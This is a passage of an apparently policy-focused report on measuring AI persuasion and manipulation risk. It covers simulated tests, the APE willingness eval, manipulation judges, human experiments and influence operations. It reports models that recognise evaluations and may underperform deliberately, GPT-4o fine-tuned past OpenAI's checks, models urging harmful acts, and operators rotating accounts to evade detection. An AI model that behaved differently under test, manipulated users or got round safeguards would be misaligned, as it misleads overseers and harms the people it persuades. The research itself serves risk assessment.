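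Signatories must also try to bring out everything a model can do, with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it. A model that refuses to write propaganda may still be able to write it, and a determined user may get around the refusal.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the untested links matter. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that a model discusses a political question with some of a country's 50 million adults. Each conversation moves a person's opinion by a few points on a 100-point scale, and half of that movement lasts. The total lasting shift is then:

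people reached × effect per conversation × share that persists

Dividing the total by 50 million gives the average shift across the country.

| People reached | Effect per conversation | Share that persists | Average lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 points | Half | 0.002 points |
| 100,000 | 4 points | Half | 0.004 points |
| 10 million | 2 points | Half | 0.2 points |
| 10 million | 4 points | Half | 0.4 points |

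The result is proportional to both the effect per conversation and the reach. In this example, the effect is uncertain by a factor of two and the reach by a factor of a hundred, so a provider would learn more from its usage data than from a better persuasion test. The provider may know how many people use its own chatbot, but it will have much less idea how many people read text that others generated with its model and posted elsewhere.

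The conclusion depends on the ranges. Testing becomes more valuable if testers do not know the effect to within a factor of ten, and a reliable finding of no effect would make reach irrelevant. The formula also assumes that people do not pass on their new opinions and that opposing campaigns do not cancel each other out. An average shift of 0.4 points might decide a very close referendum or change nothing, depending on whose opinions moved.

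### Simulated persuasion

In a simulated persuasion test, one model argues for an assigned claim and another plays a person with a starting opinion. They exchange messages for several turns. The simulated person then reports its opinion again, or a third model decides whether the persuasion worked. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) lists two other approaches, training a model to score arguments and having human experts annotate them.

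Some tests measure whether a model can get another model to do something, rather than change its opinion. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes two from OpenAI. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other to say a keyword. Actions are easier to score than opinions, but getting a model to say a word is very different from changing how a person votes.

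The scores depend heavily on the simulated target. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) compared the same three persuasion methods on four benchmarks, with the Chinese model DeepSeek writing all the persuasive messages. When DeepSeek also played the target and the judge, the methods succeeded 20% to 37% of the time on the paper's own benchmark and 78% to 100% of the time on the three older ones. The paper's benchmark bases its simulated people on experiences and on ideas from psychology. If a provider set a risk tier at 50% success, the same persuader could score below it on one benchmark and far above it on another.

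The ranking of the methods was more stable, since the "Strategic" method came first on all four benchmarks. This suggests that simulated tests might at least show which of two models is more persuasive, though *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this as well.

The researchers compared three simulated targets. The first was an ordinary language model playing a person. The second was a language model with a map of related beliefs added to its prompt. For example, somebody who thinks short videos damage attention may also think that social media make people stupid. The third was a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each related belief and updates them all by fixed rules after every message. Language models only translated between this network and ordinary conversation.

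Moore and colleagues then tried a deliberately bad persuader, which only repeated that the claim was true or false. It moved both language-model targets further than GPT-5's arguments did, by an average of 0.08 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a conversation about internet censorship, repetition raised the ordinary target's score from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 barely changed it. The Bayesian network moved less under repetition than under argument, as one would expect of a person.

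The choice of simulated person affected the rankings. Ranked against five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the bad persuader came second with the ordinary target, first with the target that had the belief map, and last with the Bayesian network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive against the network than against the language models. A provider could therefore make its model look more or less dangerous than a competitor's by choosing a different simulated person.

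The targets also had political leanings of their own. When Moore and colleagues gave the target with the belief map a strong view against letting felons vote, GPT-5 moved it by 0.92 towards support. When the target started out strongly in favour, GPT-5 could not move it at all. A tester might wrongly conclude from such results that GPT-5 is better at arguing for one side.

Moore and colleagues make a strong case against using ordinary language models as targets, but a weaker one for the network that would replace them. A language-model judge scored the network's conversations at 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for those of the other targets. But such a judge may share the blind spots of the models it rates. All three simulators made nearly the same error, about 0.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, when reproducing how particular people's beliefs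 changed. That comparison used a single claim and 76 people, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

Persuasion between current models can also range from strong to nonexistent. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested pairs of models in several settings. Gemini 3.1 had a large positive effect on Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, in two settings and a negative effect in another. Claude Opus 4.6 had no effect on either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini. Results like these matter for networks of AI agents that negotiate with one another, but they are poor evidence about people because they may reflect how a particular model was trained to respond to pressure.

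### Willingness to persuade

A test can avoid the need for a simulated person by measuring only whether the model tries to persuade. Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE) to do this. They argue that a failed attempt still matters because the same message might work on someone more vulnerable, and a model can send it to very many people at little cost.

APE has 600 topics in six groups, ranging from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as mass murder. The test instructs a model to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is 20 or below on a 100-point scale. An evaluator model checks whether each message from the tested model attempts to persuade, and a separate tool identifies refusals. The standard test lasts three rounds because models tend to drift off the subject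 in longer conversations.

Every model tried to persuade on every harmless topic. On the plainly harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30% of cases and GPT-4o in 59%. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same harmful acts, it refused every time. Its developers had evidently trained it to refuse to help with a harmful act, but not to refuse to persuade someone else to commit it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a provider can find and fix this kind of gap before release.

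The evaluator agreed fairly well with people. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, excluding refusals because they were too easy, and the evaluator matched their majority label in 84% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66 out of a maximum of 1. The evaluator was much less accurate at judging how hard a model was trying. Its accuracy was about 86% when it only had to tell an attempt from no attempt, but about 2% on a scale with 100 levels. A risk tier based on APE could therefore depend on how many attempts a model makes, but not on how hard it tries.

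The exact percentages also depend on the set-up. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65% across five evaluators. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, the range was 57% to 74%, and the refusal rate fell from 28% to 19%. GPT-4o often complied in both set-ups, but differences of this size could change whether a model falls above or below a tier threshold of 60%.

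APE measures propensity in a narrow sense, because it tests whether a model obeys an explicit order to persuade, not whether it would start manipulating people on its own. The test fits the risk of "enabling" manipulation in the Code, since a propagandist would give such an order, but it does not fit the case of an ordinary chatbot that slowly steers its users without being asked to.

Propensity can also change after release. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, using a method designed to get past the company's checks. Across five harmful subjects, the model's rate of attempts ranged from 48% to 91% before retraining and from 93% to 100% afterwards. A regulator would have learned little about the retrained version from the original model's scores.

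### Automated judges of manipulative language

Another approach is to look for manipulative language in the model's responses. Companies usually report their safety tests in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the manipulation results in Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro came from experiments with people. The researchers have since added a count of the model's manipulative language, using an automated judge.

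The judge checks for eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and invented urgency. Akbulut and colleagues compared its results with 5,401 human annotations of individual cues. They used it only on conversations about public policy because they had validated it only on that topic. When they instructed Gemini to use manipulative cues to pursue a hidden goal, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies. When they gave Gemini a hidden goal but instructed it not to deceive people or invent facts, the judge found at least one in 8.8%.

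The 8.8% is probably the more worrying result, because it suggests that giving a model something to sell is enough to produce some manipulation. It does not measure ordinary use, where most chatbots have no hidden goal. Conversations with simulated participants showed higher rates of manipulation than those with real people, probably because the two groups behave differently. A provider that relied on simulation alone would have overstated how often its model manipulates people.

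The number of manipulative replies poorly predicted their effect on participants. The explicit instruction produced over three times as many manipulative replies, but it often made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, while attacks on other groups correlated with more. The authors did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so any single one could be due to chance, but together they do not support using the count as a substitute for measuring effect.

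Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, reached a similar result with judges that other researchers had built. They took 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, some of them with a version that had a hidden aim. They scored each conversation with four published methods and compared the scores with how much the person's belief had changed. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the change, at 0.14. The correlations for the detectors of specific kinds of manipulation were all close to zero.

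Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict the change directly from the conversation. The predictions correlated better with the actual change, at 0.38 to 0.46, but were still wrong by an average of 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. The best model's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everybody.

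A risk assessment needs the average across many people more than a forecast for each person, and individual errors partly cancel out in an average. The models' average errors ranged from about 1.6 points too low to 2.8 points too high. A provider might start to worry about an election when an effect reaches about two or three points, so this bias could hide a real effect or produce a false one.

The judges are still useful. Shen and colleagues note that detecting deceptive language is valuable in itself, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. That is a good reason for a company to reduce manipulation. But the Code defines the risk as a distortion of behaviour or beliefs, so a signatory that reports only a count of manipulative phrases has not estimated that risk.

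### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Their benchmark measures how reliably a model detects evaluations and how easy a given test is to recognise. Its transcripts include evaluations from current system cards.

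*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. The classifiers scored above 0.7 for every model, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not prove that the models act on the difference, and some of the signal may come from the format of the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions.

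If a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, the results will probably understate the risk. The model might refuse to persuade in a test but comply with a real customer, or argue less well than it can. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* describes benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds" for this reason. APE seems especially easy to recognise as a test, since few real users would open a conversation by opposing an act of mass murder. Tests built from real conversations should be harder to recognise.

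The Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the sources of systemic risk, and it requires testers to minimise the chance that a model deliberately underperforms. A signatory could compare a model's answers to the same request with and without obvious signs of a test. A small difference would be somewhat reassuring, but both versions might still contain a cue that the testers missed.

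### Whether societal harms belong in safety assessment

This kind of assessment has so many weak links that one could reasonably conclude it is the wrong kind for societal harms. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, comes close to that conclusion. It starts from system safety, the branch of engineering that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants within an acceptable level of risk. System safety methods require engineers to identify a harm, analyse its causes and likelihood, and decide whether the risk is tolerable.

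Fearnley and colleagues agree that AI safety should cover more than physical harm, but they don't think it should cover systemic harms such as the erosion of democratic norms. These harms are indirect and slow, and they depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the technology. Fearnley and colleagues cite earlier work that calls such risks "non-testable" because nobody can identify them from a model's outputs. They also worry that "safety" will lose its meaning if it includes every bad outcome. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this to making a workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination and retaining laid-off workers.

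An alternative proposal is to add psychological harm, including harm from manipulation. Psychologists already have ways to measure distress, and engineers could fit this harm into existing methods such as the bow-tie diagram, which places an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards in between.

The objection to testing is largely right about the final harms in the causal chain. No test of a model alone can give the probability that it will damage a country's public debate, and a provider that derived such a figure from simulated conversations would mislead its regulator. But the alternative leaves out much of what the Code covers. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and a voter whom a chatbot misleads about a candidate in a pleasant conversation may feel no distress.

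The argument about what engineers can assess also does not establish what the law requires. The Code lets signatories use interviews, surveys and expert panels, so they may still be able to assess a harm that a model test cannot capture. The worry about stretching the word "safety" is even weaker here, because the AI Act's term is "systemic risk".

The case for partial indicators is that many decisions do not require evidence about the whole chain from model behaviour to harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that the model's behaviour is the main thing a tester can reliably observe before release. If a new version argues for violence where the old one refused, the provider has a reason to delay it, regardless of how readers would have been affected. The same test can show whether a safeguard still works after an update.

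Comparing versions could also help show whether a risk is "specific" to the most advanced models in Hacker and colleagues' sense, which depends more on the difference between models than on the absolute level of harm. Tests of willingness can provide part of this comparison fairly well. Simulated persuasion could provide more, but only if the ranking of models stayed the same when testers changed the simulated person. In Moore and colleagues' work, the ranking changed.

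A low score is much harder to use than a high one. The model might be safe, but it might also have recognised the test, the judge might have looked for the wrong cues, or the simulated person might have been unusually stubborn. Even an accurate low score would not show that the overall risk is small if the model reaches tens of millions of people. A provider that wants to release a model based on a low score also needs evidence about how many people the model will reach, and at least some results from real people to show that the test measures what it is meant to.

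## Persuasion experiments with people

Simple repetition sometimes persuades simulated people, so testing whether a chatbot changes people's minds requires real participants. In the usual experiment, participants state an opinion, a computer randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation or a comparison group, and they state their opinion again. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups afterwards is good evidence that the conversation caused it. It is much less certain that people would have the same conversation outside the experiment, or that it would have the same effect if they did.

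### What one point means

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. They measured the effect as the average final rating of people whom a chatbot tried to persuade, minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

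An effect of one point could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that one person in fifty moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. The researchers call the unit a "percentage point", which readers can easily take to mean that one per cent of people changed sides. Whether anyone changes sides depends on where they started. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 now supports the policy, while someone who moves from 10 to 20 still opposes it.

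Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both the average change in opinion and the change in the share of people supporting a policy. One openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved opinion by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued, so the average understated how many people changed sides. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans hold firm views on it, and the relationship between the two measures would probably be different for abortion or immigration.

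The comparison group also affects the result. A chatbot looks more persuasive when the comparison group watches an unrelated video than when it is given one-sided arguments, since the arguments persuade some people too. Researchers therefore can't rank models by comparing figures from different studies.

### Model size and training

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants had to complete only two turns of conversation to earn their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The average effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further by talking with people than by showing them a 200-word message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues describe the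 earlier studies with that result as smaller.

Larger models persuaded somewhat better. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, or 1.8 among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. There was no reliable relationship among commercial models, which developers train further by their own undisclosed methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are thought to be the same size. GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger than either, moved people by 10.5. The training compute that the AI Act uses for its threshold therefore seems to matter less for persuasion than the training that comes after it.

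The researchers also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. First, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no significant difference. Second, they trained a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

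Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

The warning needs a qualification, because the small model only wrote the drafts. The reward model that chose between them was much larger, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had customised through OpenAI's service. Anyone copying the method would need a comparable judge and tens of thousands of conversations in which real people had reported their opinions. A state would have little trouble getting the money and data, however, and a strong open model could probably do the judging today. The researchers also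 think their method understates what is possible, because the reward model chose only between replies written under the same instructions.

Hacker and colleagues' reading of "specific" requires comparing models, and these results complicate that comparison. Bigger models persuade better when trained the same way, but modifying a small model can close the gap between it and a commercial one. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the regulator compares models as released or as other people can adapt them.

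### Prompts and personal data

Instructions affected how persuasive the models were about as much as special training did. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight prompts, seven based on a theory of persuasion and one that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence, and moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Prompts to listen at length before arguing, or to appeal to the other person's moral values, were less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

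Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the facts-and-evidence prompt and found no overall advantage. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points of support to 11. A provider that tests its model with a single prompt could therefore easily miss the prompt that makes it most persuasive. The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations. Urging people to do something, such as sign a petition, had the strongest association with persuasion, while citing sources and numbers had no significant association. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the tactics at random.

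Many people worry most about messages that a model tailors to each voter, and the Code mentions personalised targeting in its definition of harmful manipulation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, argue that the work of profiling people and the lack of dialogue with them used to limit this practice, and that language models may remove both limits. They had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some debaters personal details about their opponent. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had those details.

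The much larger experiments found a smaller effect from personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models participants' starting opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. These results do not show how persuasive a chatbot could be with a year of someone's private conversations, which would contain much more information than a questionnaire.

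### Accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each one. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt shifted people's views by about 16 points, but nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

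The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. If so, a provider that trains its model to be truthful may protect users from false beliefs without making the model much less persuasive.

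### Voters and campaign advertisements

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant talked for a few rounds with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do in experiments. The researchers also found shifts in opinion on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

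Evidence about policy persuaded participants more than arguments about a candidate's character did. In all three countries, the models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia (2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiment is weak evidence about covert influence.

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier experiments on other people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made the comparison directly in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which reports two experiments with about 10,400 Americans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher speaking in support of immigrant students, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than short campaign advertisements.

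In the first of two 2026 experiments, Chen, Kalla and Le found that four newer models raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points on average, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. The two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. The models almost never refused to persuade, though in one conversation in the second experiment Claude set out both sides instead.

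This is some of the better evidence that the risk grows with each generation of models, but the comparison is imperfect. The chatbots in the later study typically wrote over 600 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier one, so part of the improvement may come from writing more.

### Human persuaders

People paid to persuade are a harder test for a language model than advertisements, because they can reply. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), language models and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards particular answers in a quiz that rewarded correct answers. Some persuaders argued for the correct answer and others for a wrong one. A Claude model was more persuasive than the humans in both cases.

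Those persuaders were ordinary online workers. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much better persuaders and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The comparison group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Average effect on a 0–100 scale |
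|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

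The speed and length of the AI's replies seem to explain most of the gap. The AI answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The result therefore applies to typed conversation and may not extend to door-to-door canvassing, where people speak instead of typing and can be seen and heard.

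The advantage also appeared when participants made a real decision about how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

Not every comparison between models and people gives this result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and attributes much of the variation between them to context. It predates the 2026 experiments, which used stronger models.

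### Persuasion and manipulation

Nearly all of these figures measure persuasion, but the Code and Article 5 of the AI Act are about manipulation. A ten-point shift in a participant's view counts the same whether the participant heard five true facts or five invented ones. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence on what people believe or do. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that people can examine, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

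Their experiments with Gemini 3 Pro had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and health. Some participants divided imaginary money between two invented funds, and others chose between two invented food supplements. A third of participants read one-sided information cards instead of using the chatbot. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal. For about half of them, Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative tactics.

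The table gives the share of people who had switched sides by the end, among those whose first opinion went against the goal. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | Information cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

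Comparing the last two columns gives a rough estimate of what manipulation adds to one-sided advocacy. It added about three points on policy and investments, a difference that could easily be chance, and 14 points on health. Most of the change on policy and investments therefore came from talking with a biased adviser, and a regulator would have learned little about manipulation from a study that reported only the total effect. The estimate is rough because Gemini used some manipulative language even when it wasn't instructed to.

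The health results may be due as much to the cards as to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues presented those cards as reviews from other users, and the cards were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on opinion. About 34% of those who read the policy cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to Gemini. The differences in donations to a campaign group were not statistically significant. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on almost every measure. This is a problem for an EU regulator because none of the three countries is in the EU. Of the experiments described here, only the Polish one took place in a member state.

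Even this design does not show whether people ended up worse off, because ethics rules prevent researchers from doing real harm and neither fund was plainly the wrong choice. The quiz that Liu and colleagues used comes closer to measuring harm, because its questions have right answers and a wrong answer costs the participant money. Honest persuasion raised people's scores and deceptive persuasion lowered them. The loss was trivial, but it left participants worse off, which a change of opinion on immigration may not do.

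Evaluators cannot rely on asking people whether they were deceived. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

### How long the effects last

Most experiments end within minutes of the conversation. A few research teams went back to their participants.

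| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o only | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The result also depends on the measure. The 57% refers to average opinion on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues report that the share of people who supported the main policy was about 13 percentage points higher straight after the conversation and about 5 points higher later, or roughly 40% of the original effect.

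In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter much more than one held months earlier. Because some of the AI's effect lasted, participants were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

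### The cost of a persuaded voter

In these experiments, survey companies pay participants for their attention, and no rival campaign answers the chatbot. Outside them, people can close the window, hear the other side or distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a short general warning before the conversation also gives some protection.

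In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of getting people's attention. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 reward, and calculated the cost of recruiting people through the survey company Prolific. A conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68. If each conversation produces a lasting shift of five percentage points, 20 conversations yield one additional supporter for $48 to $74.

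The estimate for ordinary campaigning is based on two assumptions: showing an advertisement to 1,000 people costs $50, or 5 cents a view, and the real effect is only 1% of the effect in the survey, or 0.05 percentage points. Dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.

The chatbot looks cheaper largely because Chen and colleagues counted only 1% of the advertisement's effect but all of the chatbot's. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. Using the median, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot raises its cost to between $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, but a risk assessment should not compare $48–$74 for the chatbot with $100 for the advertisement without explaining these assumptions.

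Their figures on attention are more reliable. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and could quietly instruct the chatbot to favour one side whenever a subject comes up. To test this, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of basic income when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version.

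Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary within the group). A single open conversation at the end moved the opinions of people who had used the ordinary version by 0.36, about ten times as much. The eight-week effect was barely statistically significant in a test that looked for an effect in one direction only, and the seven weekly surveys during that period showed no detectable effect.

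One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested topics because so few people were reaching the subject by themselves.

The rarity of the hidden arguments only partly explains their small effect, since Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of just 0.068 even among people who received them. A passing mention is also much weaker than a debate. The hidden sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. The timing of the surveys also favours the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If an open conversation keeps about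 40% of its effect after a month, the effect to compare would be closer to 0.14 than 0.36, which is still about twice the effect of the hidden arguments on those who received them.

Participants rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that slanted its chatbot more strongly would risk losing customers, and outside auditors could look for the slant by asking it the same questions over time.

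The experiment covers only a mild version of the threat. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be discreet, and they changed its instructions rather than training it to persuade. However, they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more openings than it would normally have. An election campaign would create a different kind of opening, because people would raise the subject themselves. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote. On a service with a billion conversations a week, those shares would be five million and 100,000 conversations.

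## Observed influence operations and elections

Apart from experiments, the main evidence on political persuasion comes from AI companies' reports on covert campaigns and from audits of what chatbots tell voters. In an influence operation, people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are or what they want. Such operations fit the Code's definition of harmful manipulation better than most societal harms do, because the people running them are plainly pursuing a strategy.

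### How operators use models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators were governments, state media, firms selling influence, domestic political operators and an exiled opposition movement. They used Claude largely for office work, such as translating articles, inventing biographies for fake reporters and writing software to manage fake accounts. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president.

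LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, sometimes rewriting a real story with opposite political slants for different readers. One person in Bangladesh ran a program that requested invented news in fixed batches, and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

Google saw similar use of its Gemini models for research, writing and translation. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the company had not found the resulting material in circulation, and none of these attempts had produced "breakthrough capabilities". It did find videos from the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload that used a suspected voice clone to impersonate a real journalist.

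The operators in Anthropic's influence cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. The cases therefore offer little evidence that the risk is "specific" (in Hacker and colleagues' sense) to the most advanced models, although they cannot show what the same operators would achieve with a stronger model.

When companies find an operation, they ban its accounts and often share identifying details with social media platforms, but the operators can often carry on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

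The campaign still found almost no audience. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals may have hindered the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

### The International Burke Institute

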